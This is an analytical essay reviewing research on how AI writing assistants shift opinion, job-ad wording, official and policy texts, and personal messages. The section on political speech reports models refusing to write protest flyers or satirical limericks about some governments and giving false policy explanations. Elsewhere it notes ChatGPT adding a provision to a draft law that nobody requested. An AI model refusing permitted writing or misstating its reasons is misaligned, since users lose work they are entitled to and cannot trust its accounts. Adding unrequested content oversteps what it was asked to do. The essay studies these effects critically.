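With 60% of users using AI, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit. That was the highest ratio among many combinations of stubbornness and initial opinion, and a ratio can be large because the single-edit bias is close to zero. The shift itself was largest when opinions were almost evenly divided and the AI favored the minority.

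### How realistic the model is

The simulations use a real network and real edits, but the people are simulated. Experiments with human participants have supported the original Friedkin–Johnsen model, but none have tested the version with AI.

The model assumes that readers perceive the whole shift that the classifiers measured. If part of that shift is only a change of style, readers' opinions may change less than the model predicts. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made paragraphs slightly more persuasive, whichever side the writer was on. Such an effect could push the two sides further apart without changing the average opinion.

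In the model, people also adjust their opinions in response to everyone they follow, however much they disagree. In reality, many would ignore a post from the other side or react against it. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to models in which people listen only to those whose views are close to their own. The model also leaves out news and events, either of which could easily outweigh a small bias in the wording of posts.

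The model also assumes that users accept every edit and that the AI's bias stays the same until opinions settle. The assumption about edits is plausible, since most writers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues left the AI's text unchanged. But the bias may not stay the same, because products change. LinkedIn offered a button to improve posts for more than two years, then withdrew it shortly after the researchers submitted their paper. A round has no fixed length, so we can't use the model to work out whether two years is long enough for a shift to build up.

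The model may underestimate the effect because it assumes that an edited post influences its readers but not its writer. In the co-writing experiments, writers' own opinions moved toward the slant of the assistant.

A platform could test the central prediction by offering an editing tool in some randomly chosen communities but not others. If the model is right, opinions in the communities with the tool should shift even among people who never use it, and shift more among those who follow many of its users. If only the wording of posts changed, the tool would have altered how the public conversation looks without changing what people think.

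## Does the wording of a job ad change who applies?

Job ads offer a more direct test of whether small changes in wording affect readers, because a reader either applies or doesn't. Researchers were studying this well before employers had AI to write ads. They mostly wanted to know whether wording discourages women from applying for jobs that men usually do.

Much of this work concerns gender-coded wording, words that people stereotypically link to men, such as "decisive", or to women, such as "supportive". An employer may use these words without thinking about gender. If they affect who applies, an AI assistant that adds or removes them could also affect who applies, without the employer having asked for that.

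### Two lists of words

Later studies build on Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*. The researchers used earlier research on stereotypes to compile lists of 42 masculine words and word stems (such as "ambitious", "compete" and "lead") and 40 feminine ones (such as "support", "understand" and "loyal"). They then calculated what percentage of the words in real ads came from each list.

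In 493 ads from two Canadian job sites, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for jobs held mostly by men, such as plumber and programmer, and 0.70% for jobs held mostly by women, such as nurse and bookkeeper. That difference is less than one word in a 300-word ad. A set of 3,640 ads for student work placements showed a similar difference (1.12% and 0.91%). The share of feminine words did not differ significantly between the two kinds of jobs in either set.

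The lists pick up what a job involves as well as how the employer describes it. The stem "analy" matches every mention of a data analyst, "child" matches any ad for childcare, and "respon" matches the heading "Responsibilities". Some of the difference between occupations may therefore come from the work itself.

To see whether wording affects readers, Gaucher and colleagues wrote masculine and feminine versions of ads for six jobs. One ad described an engineering company as "a dominant engineering firm that boasts many leading clients" in the masculine version and "a community of engineers" in the feminine one. Among 96 students, women rated the jobs' appeal at 4.16 out of 7 with masculine wording and 4.50 with feminine wording. Men rated the jobs higher with masculine wording, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers asked what had influenced their opinions,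 nobody mentioned the wording.

Gaucher and colleagues think masculine wording makes women doubt that they would belong. In another experiment, 118 women each read one ad for a real estate agent. Those who read the masculine version found the job less appealing (3.86 vs. 4.34) and expected to fit in less well (3.71 vs. 4.09), but felt about equally able to do the job. In a statistical analysis, the difference in belonging accounted for more than half of the difference in appeal. But the researchers varied only the wording, not the women's sense of belonging, so the women may have expected to fit in because they found the job appealing.

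The wording of the test ads was also much more extreme than that of real ones. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions, about eight times their share in real ads. The gap in wording between the two versions was roughly 30 times the gap between ads for men's and women's occupations on the Canadian job sites. If the effect is proportional to the gap, the gap in real ads would change women's ratings by about a hundredth of a point on the seven-point scale.

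Some versions of the ads also described different benefits. The feminine ad for an administrative assistant mentioned work/life balance, while the masculine one promised impressive salaries. A woman who preferred the feminine ad may have been responding to the benefits rather than the wording.

### From ratings to real inquiries

Castilla and Rho (2023) studied jobseekers' behavior in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*. They used data from an online recruiting platform covering 296,000 US job postings and 487,000 jobseekers (MIT Sloan, *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*). These jobseekers sent recruiters more than 590,000 inquiries (MIT Sloan, *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*).

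The researchers scored each posting by how stereotypically feminine its wording was. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between postings, was associated with a 0.3% increase in the probability that a woman would inquire, compared with a man. If this is a relative increase, a posting that would have drawn 1,000 inquiries from women would draw about three more.

Employers chose the wording of these postings, so other differences between the jobs could have hidden an effect or created one. *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender* points out that causation can also run the other way, because the people who already do a job can influence how employers describe it.

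Castilla and Rho therefore also ran an experiment. They recruited 2,500 jobseekers through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and about 1,500 clicked a link to learn about a part-time job as a research assistant. Each of these people was randomly shown a description with masculine, feminine or neutral wording, and a recruiter named John, a recruiter named Jennifer, or no recruiter's name. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender significantly affected how likely women were to apply.

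The experiment alone could have missed a fairly large effect. About 500 people saw each description, and if half of them were women, only a difference of around ten percentage points or more would have been easy to detect. The platform data are far more precise but don't come from random assignment. Together, the two sources make a large effect unlikely, and Castilla and Rho call the effects negligible.

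### When the grammar has a gender

In Spanish, the word for an engineer is masculine ("ingeniero") or feminine ("ingeniera"), and job ads traditionally use the masculine for everyone. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, last revised February 2026), Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested whether gender-neutral language attracts more women. They worked with Get on Board, a Latin American tech job board. For seven months in 2020, its staff edited a random half of new ads, for example by changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o" or rephrasing a sentence to avoid the masculine form. Applicants didn't know about the experiment.

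The main analysis covers 2,201 ads and 104,680 applications. On average, the editing made no difference to women's share of applicants. The estimated change was −0.1 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an increase of much more than one point.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara then considered the other ads applicants would have seen. They defined an ad's neighbors as all ads for similar jobs that appeared within three days of it, since a search would usually list them together. The share of neighbors with neutral language varied at random. If staff had edited three of an ad's seven neighbors, the share was 43%.

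In the quarter of ads with the lowest shares, about 20% on average, neutral language raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 14.6% in unedited ads. For an ad with 50 applicants, that means about nine women instead of seven. The editing had no significant effect on the other ads.

The researchers suggest this is because women treat neutral language as a sign of what an employer is like, and learn little from it when most employers use it. They tested this explanation by surveying 546 women who had graduated from coding courses run by the nonprofit Laboratoria. Each woman rated two fictional ads, one in neutral language and one in the masculine.

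The women said they were more likely to apply to the neutral ad, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. They also expected the company to be more inclusive and to offer a better work-life balance, but they didn't feel better qualified. Most of these effects were larger for the second ad a woman saw, when she had just read one in the other style.

The paper's findings on where the effect occurs changed between drafts. In the original version, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (2023), the average effect was also close to zero, but neutral language attracted more women in fields where they were already common, such as design and digital marketing, and mainly to jobs that weren't remote. The 2026 version finds no clear difference between remote and other jobs, and no difference based on how many women usually apply.

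If researchers divide the ads from one experiment in enough ways, some group will show an effect by chance. The newer result is somewhat less likely to be due to chance, because the share of neutral neighboring ads was random and the pattern disappeared, as it should, when Del Carpio and Fujiwara used ads posted a month or two later as the neighbors.

However, an increase of 3.7 points in a quarter of the ads and no change in the rest would give an average increase of 0.9 points, not a decrease of 0.1. Neutral language must have been associated with slightly fewer women in the other ads, which the researchers' explanation doesn't predict. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the safer conclusion is that there was no average effect, as both versions report.

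*The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports a German experiment that changed only the job titles in ads. It covered 1,898 ads that the job platform Workwise placed on other websites in 2021 and 2022. A randomly chosen group had gender-fair titles, such as "Entwickler:in" (developer) instead of the masculine "Entwickler".

Across all the ads, the titles made no significant difference. In business and management, though, applications from women rose by about 2.4 per ad from an average of 4.9, an increase of roughly 50%, and applications from men did not fall. There was no significant effect in marketing and sales or in IT overall, although IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry may have attracted more women (p = 0.057).

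The 50% figure has a wide margin of error, from almost no increase to nearly double. It is also probably too high, because the statistical model estimates an ad's underlying tendency to attract applications rather than the number it receives. If an ad is far from attracting its first application, that tendency can rise without producing any. About 30% of all the ads received no applications from women. Allowing for this, the increase in actual applications would be closer to a third.

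Gorny and colleagues argue that a gender-fair job title works best when women are unsure what to expect. Women hold 16% of jobs in IT, where they may be too pessimistic for a title to persuade them, and 54% in marketing and sales, where they may already expect a welcoming workplace. This is plausible, but women hold 44% of jobs in business and management, and a ten-point difference seems small to explain a large effect there and none in marketing and sales. The 2023 draft on Latin America also reported an effect in digital marketing.

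### Style compared with facts about the job

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In *What Job Would You Apply To?*, 5,679 people in five Latin American countries chose between paired ads for the same job, and inclusive language increased women's stated interest. But survey respondents can call a job appealing without having to apply, and when two ads are nearly identical, they have little to compare except the wording. Someone looking for work also has to consider the pay, the location and whether they can do the job, which can easily matter more than how the ad is worded.

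Even the changes to grammar had no average effect on applications, though grammar could matter more than words like "ambitious". Anyone can be ambitious, but "ingeniero" is the word for a male engineer, so it gives a woman a better reason to think that the employer pictured a man.

Wording that conveys facts about a job seems to matter more. *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) analyzed 157,888 ads that had received 6.45 million applications on an Indian job portal. About 8% of the ads openly asked for a man or a woman. The researchers used these ads to work out which other words employers associate with each gender.

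Ads with words about frequent travel or unusual hours, which employers associate with men, tended to offer higher pay and have a smaller share of women among their applicants. Ads with words for certain hard skills that employers associate with women tended to offer lower pay and have a larger share of women applicants. These correlations don't show whether women were responding to the words or to the jobs, but the distinction hardly matters for a phrase such as "frequent travel", because readers learn about the travel from the phrase.

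Explicit statements about who should apply can also have large effects. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite a study by Kuhn and Shen of a Chinese job board that stopped employers from asking for men. In the affected ads, women's share of applicants rose by almost five percentage points, from 5.6%. They also cite an experiment by Coffman and colleagues, in which clearly stating the required qualifications made qualified women 28 percentage points more likely to apply, compared with 6% when the requirements were ambiguous.

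These results make sense if jobseekers read ads mainly for information. A woman who learns that she meets the requirements, or that the employer will consider her, has a much better reason to apply than one who reads "supportive" instead of "assertive".

### What an AI draft changes

An AI assistant drafting a job ad is usually told the occupation but not who will read the ad. If it imitates typical ads for that occupation, it will probably reproduce the small differences that Gaucher and colleagues found. It can also use masculine or feminine wording if asked. For their study of AI recruiters, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi had Google's Gemini 3 Flash draft ads of both kinds. One of the researchers then checked the drafts against the 2011 word lists and edited them.

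Counting such words in AI drafts is easy but can be misleading. In the invented ad from the beginning, the manager's blunt sentence about Saturdays and hand-holding contains no word from either list. The polished version contains one, "challenge", from the masculine list. That is one word in 20, or 5%, about five times the usual share in real ads. By this measure, the assistant made the ad more masculine, although most readers would find it friendlier.

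The count also doesn't capture the change from "most Saturdays" to "some weekends". If unusual hours deter some women, as the Indian data suggest, the polished ad might attract more women. But some of them wouldn't have applied if they had known the real hours, so a larger share of women among the applicants wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

In the real job post that Wiles and Horton quote, the AI draft turned "someone" into "an expert" with time management skills. None of these words is on the lists, but the draft set a higher and vaguer standard. Given Coffman and colleagues' results, this standard could discourage qualified women more than a few masculine adjectives would.

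A useful audit of AI-written ads would therefore start from employers' notes, check whether the assistant had changed the hours, travel, pay or required qualifications, and count the gender-coded words it had added. It would have to cover many occupations, and researchers would need to repeat it for new models, since the gender differences in ChatGPT's reference letters have changed between versions.

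If an AI company made its assistant always use gender-neutral language, the first employers to use it might attract more women. But the experiment in Latin America suggests this advantage would shrink as other employers adopted the same assistant.

The language would also become a less reliable sign of an employer's attitudes. Gorny and colleagues gave 178 people with hiring experience a choice of job titles, and those who chose gender-fair ones did so more because they supported gender equality than because they thought the titles would attract applicants. A woman who sees such a title today can reasonably infer something about the employer, but she couldn't if software added gender-fair titles to every ad.

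Del Carpio and Fujiwara note that neutral language could still have effects over a longer period than they studied, for example by encouraging women to train for a field.

### When AI reads the ad

Job boards and staffing agencies also use AI to match people with jobs, so wording that human readers ignore could still affect who sees an ad. In September 2026, Kitahara and Yamaguchi of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit reported testing this with six small models that anyone can download. Each model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile was always the same except for the label "Male" or "Female".

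Half of the 40 ads used agentic wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used communal wording, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The table shows the average ratings.

| Candidate's label | Agentic ads | Communal ads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Male | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

The difference was statistically significant for women but not for men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic wording lowers women's scores. The models may instead have mainly favored women for communal jobs, since the table shows that women scored 0.42 points higher than men on the communal ads but only 0.13 points lower on the agentic ones. Ratings of neutral ads would help settle this, but the experiment compared only the two styles.

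The ads also described different jobs, with titles such as "Regional Director" for the agentic ads and "Patient Care Coordinator" for the communal ones. When the researchers hid the titles, the difference for women was still 0.69 points, so the titles alone don't explain it. But the descriptions were still of different work, and the models may have been responding to stereotypes about that work rather than to the adjectives. Writing ads for the same job in both styles, as Gaucher and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the job.

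A second experiment, on race, did keep the job title the same. One version of each ad stressed equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". With the second version, the average rating fell from 8.45 to 6.25 for Black candidates and from 7.16 to 6.16 for White candidates. This is stronger evidence that wording affects AI recruiters. But some of the inclusive ads said that candidates from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome, so the models may have been following the employer's apparent preference.

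When the same models played jobseekers, those given a female identity rated agentic and communal ads almost equally (8.35 and 8.47). A model's response to an ad therefore depends on the role it is given, so an employer can't use simulated applicants to check how an AI recruiter will treat real ones. The models were far smaller than today's leading systems, which may respond differently.

### An experiment on AI drafts and applicants

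A field experiment could test whether AI drafting changes who applies by offering AI drafts at random, as Wiles and Horton did, and recording applicants' gender, as Del Carpio and Fujiwara did.

A job board would ask employers to submit their own job descriptions. For each job, it would randomly publish the employer's description, an ordinary AI rewrite, or an AI rewrite told to keep every fact and requirement unchanged. Employers would have to agree to this in advance and could correct errors before publication. The board should randomize after employers submit their descriptions. Wiles and Horton found that offering an AI draft leads more employers to post a job, so if the board randomized earlier, the groups would contain different kinds of employers.

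The researchers would compare each published ad with the employer's description, then record how many women and men saw the ad, applied, met the requirements and got the job. Recording who saw the ad is essential if the board uses AI to recommend jobs. Otherwise, if the system showed the ad to fewer women, the resulting drop in their applications could look like a reaction to the wording.

The board should also vary the share of ads rewritten by AI, perhaps 10% in some job categories and weeks and 90% in others. This would show whether an effect that helps the first employers to use an assistant lasts once nearly all employers use one.

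Such an experiment would need more ads than the one in Latin America. With 2,201 ads, Del Carpio and Fujiwara had a good chance of detecting an average change of about two percentage points in women's share of applicants. Detecting a one-point change would take roughly 8,000 ads with two groups, and more with three.

If ordinary rewrites changed the applicant pool but rewrites that preserved the facts did not, employers would have more reason to check the hours and requirements in an AI draft than its choice of adjectives. If both kinds of rewrite changed the pool equally, style would matter more than the existing field experiments suggest.

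## What happens when policy and official texts are drafted with AI?

An unrequested change could do more harm in an official text than in a job ad, because a law or regulation also affects people who never read it. The change would first have to survive the reviews, debates and votes that most official texts go through.

### How much official text involves AI

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated AI's share of 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, for the collection as a whole rather than text by text. The share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% by that autumn and 13.7% a year later. In company releases on the distribution service Newswire, it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023. Growth then slowed, either because most willing users had already adopted AI or because newer models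 were harder to detect.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. They applied it to 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Parliament. The table shows the share of texts the detector flagged.

| | UK, 2021 | UK, January–April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
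|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text flagged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | <0.1% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The earlier figure for each country is the detector's false positive rate, because ChatGPT did not exist yet. The measured growth since then may be somewhat exaggerated, because the detector was trained on the output of recent models and may recognize AI text from 2026 more easily than AI text from 2023. The researchers left out speeches, because transcripts can mix prepared text with spontaneous talk. They searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no disclosure of AI use.

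Evidence on drafting laws with AI is mostly anecdotal. Preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union show that 88% of parliaments use AI in some way, but that includes uses other than drafting (Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). Four staff members in the US House of Representatives told Politico that drafting with AI is becoming routine (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). In the European Parliament, officials worry about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*).

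### A water-meter law and a plan for federal rules

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen meters. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* quotes his one-sentence prompt in full. ChatGPT's draft also exempted owners from paying their water bill until the department replaced the meter. "I thought it was a good idea, and I kept it," Rosário said, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

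The council passed the law unanimously. Rosário had not told the other 35 councillors where the text came from, and The Independent reports that he presented it unchanged. The council's drafting office had noticed that the first version was incomplete, and he went back to ChatGPT for the rest. Anyone checking a bill can see that it is unfinished, but the extra exemption looked like something a councillor might have wanted.

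Rosário argued that councillors often copy the wording of another city's law, and that ChatGPT does much the same. Copied laws can contain provisions nobody asked for, but a council that copies a law can ask the other city how it worked, which it can't do with a provision from ChatGPT.

The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI to draft federal regulations. ProPublica reports that in December 2025 an official showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could do this. The presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department was aiming for "good enough" rules. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

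In the preambles of these documents, an agency explains why it prefers one rule to another, says who will bear the costs and answers objections. According to one employee, the presenter described most of what goes into the preambles as "word salad". If officials treat them as filler, they may leave the model to choose the reasons for a rule they have already decided on.

### Where values enter a policy text

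Values can enter a policy or official text through the options it lists, the people whose interests it names, how certain it sounds and the objections it leaves out. This invented example shows all four in a summary of a public consultation.

A town proposes to replace its library's staffed counter with self-service machines, which it says might allow longer opening hours. Four hundred people respond: 240 welcome longer hours, 120 say they would miss the staff, and 24 discuss other matters. The remaining 16 are blind residents, who say they couldn't use the machines and would stop coming. They ask the town to staff the counter two mornings a week.

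An assistant summarizes the responses: "Most respondents welcomed the longer opening hours. Some had concerns about the change, which clear signage and training could address."

The longer hours were only a possibility, but the summary presents them as settled. It refers to the blind residents only as part of "some", and it omits both their warning that they would stop coming and their proposal. It also makes signage and training, which nobody suggested, look like the obvious answer. A councillor who reads only the summary won't know there was a third option.

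A person could write the same two sentences. Giving the 16 residents their own sentence would also be a value judgment, because 4% of the responses would then take up a large share of the summary. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, 2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni distinguishes gathering and organizing knowledge for lawmakers from exercising legislative judgment. The library example suggests this line is hard to draw, since anyone who summarizes the responses has to decide which objections deserve a mention.

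In experiments, models shifted the stance of social media posts they edited, but those experiments did not involve policy texts. Research on summaries is more relevant to policy drafting.

### Whether summaries keep minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether AI summaries represent unusual opinions as well as common ones. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. They used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored summaries by 18 models.

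To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented people who said yes less well than the other respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

These gaps are larger than they look because the researchers compressed the original five-point ratings into half of the 0-to-1 scale. A gap of 0.08 equals about 0.64 points on the five-point scale, and 0.02 equals 0.16.

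People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions whose content differed from the rest. The average gaps were similar, at 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, although the two methods mostly picked out different people. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002.

The pattern is consistent, but the judge model's scores are imprecise. Their correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20. A gap also isn't necessarily unfair, because a short summary has to leave something out, and rare opinions are the natural ones to omit.

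The study did not include summaries written by people, who have the same problem. *A System for Interleaving Discussion and Summarization in Online Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which one group working in a shared document voted on two summaries of a disagreement. A member of the majority then moved the minority's version to the bottom. Another group, using software designed for summarizing discussions, revised its summaries to include the other opinions. This suggests that how people organize the work can matter as much as who or what writes the summary.

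### The UK government's consultation tool

The UK government's tool, Consult, reads all the responses to a consultation question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. It then assigns each response to one or more themes and counts them, and officials write up the findings themselves. The list is therefore the main place where values can enter. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool, gives "freedom of choice" as a possible theme. "Opposition to regulation" might cover many of the same responses but would make them sound less sympathetic.

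*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, tested the tool on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and could change them, but left them unchanged in 73% of 70,738 cases. In a separate round, two reviewers checked the same responses, and their final choices matched in 65% of cases. The team concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

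The comparison favors the tool because both reviewers started from its answer, so each could agree with it more often than with the other reviewer. If each reviewer independently left 73% of the answers alone, both would leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). In the other cases, they would match only if they made identical changes. Reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted some themes they wouldn't have chosen on their own. A fairer test would have people sort the responses without seeing Consult's answer.

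Reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, which suggests that Consult misses points more often than it invents them. These corrections barely affected which themes ranked highest. But the ranking check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so it would have left out the 16 blind residents in the library example.

Consult did equally well for people with and without a disability. Reviewers found that 4.41% of responses from disabled people and 4.39% of those from others raised a point missing from the list of themes. This is good evidence against bias between these groups, but it doesn't show how well the tool handles rare opinions within either group.

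### What models refuse to write

A model can also affect political texts by refusing to write them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it sent ten models from six companies requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

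Two of the seven prompts asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others. The Board counted a limerick with no criticism as a refusal, so these percentages include some evasions. The figures don't show whether the flyers the models wrote were milder for some governments than for others.

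Some models gave reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the Board had sent the request from Australia. Other models claimed to have a policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

Three other prompts asked for a yes or no opinion. Models refused these about equally often for both groups of countries, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger. That advice may be sensible for someone in Phnom Penh, but it is less helpful to an exile in Melbourne who wants a press release. The danger of attending a protest also doesn't apply to a request for a limerick about a king.

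The two prompts for criticism produced up to 4,000 responses, but these cover only ten places, so one or two unusual countries could shift the averages considerably. The Board used only English and doesn't claim to know the cause. One possible cause is the training text. Fortune (2026) describes a Nature study that found that Chinese state media enters training data and can influence answers about China. That wouldn't explain refusals about Thailand or Saudi Arabia, where general caution about dangerous situations seems at least as likely.

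The Board wants companies to tell users when legal restrictions or government pressure have influenced an answer. This would help a campaigner who gets a refusal, since they could try another model or write the flyer themselves. It would help even more when the model produces a text that is milder than the campaigner intended, without any notice of the change.

### The case for using AI, and the safeguards

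The strongest argument for AI is that governments already struggle to read and write everything they should. According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysing consultation responses manually can cost up to £100,000 and take months. Public Sector Executive reports that in a review of the water industry, the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult also draws up themes from all the responses, rather than the sample that human analysts usually use, so it could be better at finding a rare objection.

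Small countries may also have too few people to write laws. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters and suggests that AI could help. It adds that many Caribbean laws are not readily available online, which makes AI less useful there.

A model won't necessarily write official texts in plain language, though people also hope for that. In the Dutch experiment on application letters, ChatGPT reduced errors but made the text harder to read.

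Drafting faster with AI doesn't save time overall if checking the draft takes longer. One person who has advised the House's drafting office told Politico that its lawyers need more time to fix an AI-drafted bill than to write one from scratch. In the European Parliament, lawyers spent two days proving that an AI tool had given a member wrong legal advice. As with AI-written job posts, one person often saves time while someone else has to deal with the result.

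Defenders of these tools mostly point to human review. Officials approve Consult's themes and can look up the original responses. An MHCLG Digital (2026) account of pilots of a similar tool for local planning concludes that it works best with professional oversight. The European Parliament's planned rules would require members to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it goes out.

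People can check a tool's work less closely as they come to trust it. The UK government says it will soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they will still review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. Nobody would then routinely add the themes that Consult misses in individual responses, which was the most common correction in the disability benefits test.

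### The missing evidence on final policy

None of these studies compared policies that officials drafted with AI to policies they drafted without it, or randomly assigned officials or legislators to write with or without an assistant. The reviewers in the Consult evaluation only ticked boxes, and the reports from Congress and the European Parliament rest on interviews and speeches.

In Porto Alegre, a provision nobody requested passed into law, and we know about it only because Rosário chose to reveal his prompt. Members of the European Parliament don't yet have to disclose that AI helped with an amendment, and even a disclosure wouldn't show which ideas came from the model. If offices kept their instructions to the AI, its draft and the final text, researchers could count how many unrequested provisions reach a vote and how many become law.

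## Does a personal letter or essay drafted by AI still speak for its author?

The reader of an apology, a message to a partner, an application essay or a dating profile wants to learn something about the writer from it, whereas a regulation works the same way whoever worded it. If an assistant shifts the emphasis of an apology, the writer may end up apologizing for the wrong thing.

### Personal messages in Claude conversations

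In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team had Claude models classify and summarize the conversations so that no researcher needed to read them.

The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for harm instead. The potential for value judgment distortion arises when a user leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is in the wrong and accepting the answer. The potential for action distortion arises when a user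 largely hands over actions that involve their values, such as deciding what to write to that partner.

In one of the paper's examples, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect the person's position, they have acted against their values, even though those values haven't changed. By this definition, an AI-written comment is not a distortion if it says what the person believes.

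Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study.

| Level | Value judgment distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 conversations | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe level for actions requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Asking for one breakup text and sending it would probably count as mild or moderate, so the severe rate is a poor measure of how often people send personal messages that an AI wrote.

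About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% includes conversations in which the AI could confirm a user's false beliefs, so it isn't the share of personal messages that misrepresent their senders.

Among conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, the most common pattern was the AI writing a complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In some, the AI supplied romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending. Users asked for these messages with questions such as "what should I say" and appeared to send them with little or no change. Anthropic stresses that these users "are not being passively manipulated". This differs from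 the hidden slant in the co-writing experiments because these users knowingly gave the task to the AI.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and later regretted it. To protect privacy, the summaries of conversations reword what users wrote. They include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

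The true number is probably higher, because the method detects regret only when someone returns to the same conversation to express it. A user whose message was well received had little reason to come back and say that it didn't sound like them. But regret is also an ambiguous sign, because many of these messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel, and people regret messages they wrote themselves when those go badly. Without a comparison group of people who wrote alone, the study can't show that AI drafts cause more regret.

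Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They gave it less often when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's words against their values. Regret counted as one of those signs, so the lower ratings partly follow from how these cases were defined. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a sender's satisfaction with a draft as proof that it expresses what they want to say.

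### Whose voice an AI essay resembles

Application essays show admissions staff things about an applicant that grades can't. Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, asked which applicants an AI essay sounds like. They collected 143,156 essays by Latino applicants to the University of California and 10,619 by applicants to an engineering school at a private university, all written before ChatGPT's release. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the same questions, and used software to measure 76 features of style, such as the share of long words.

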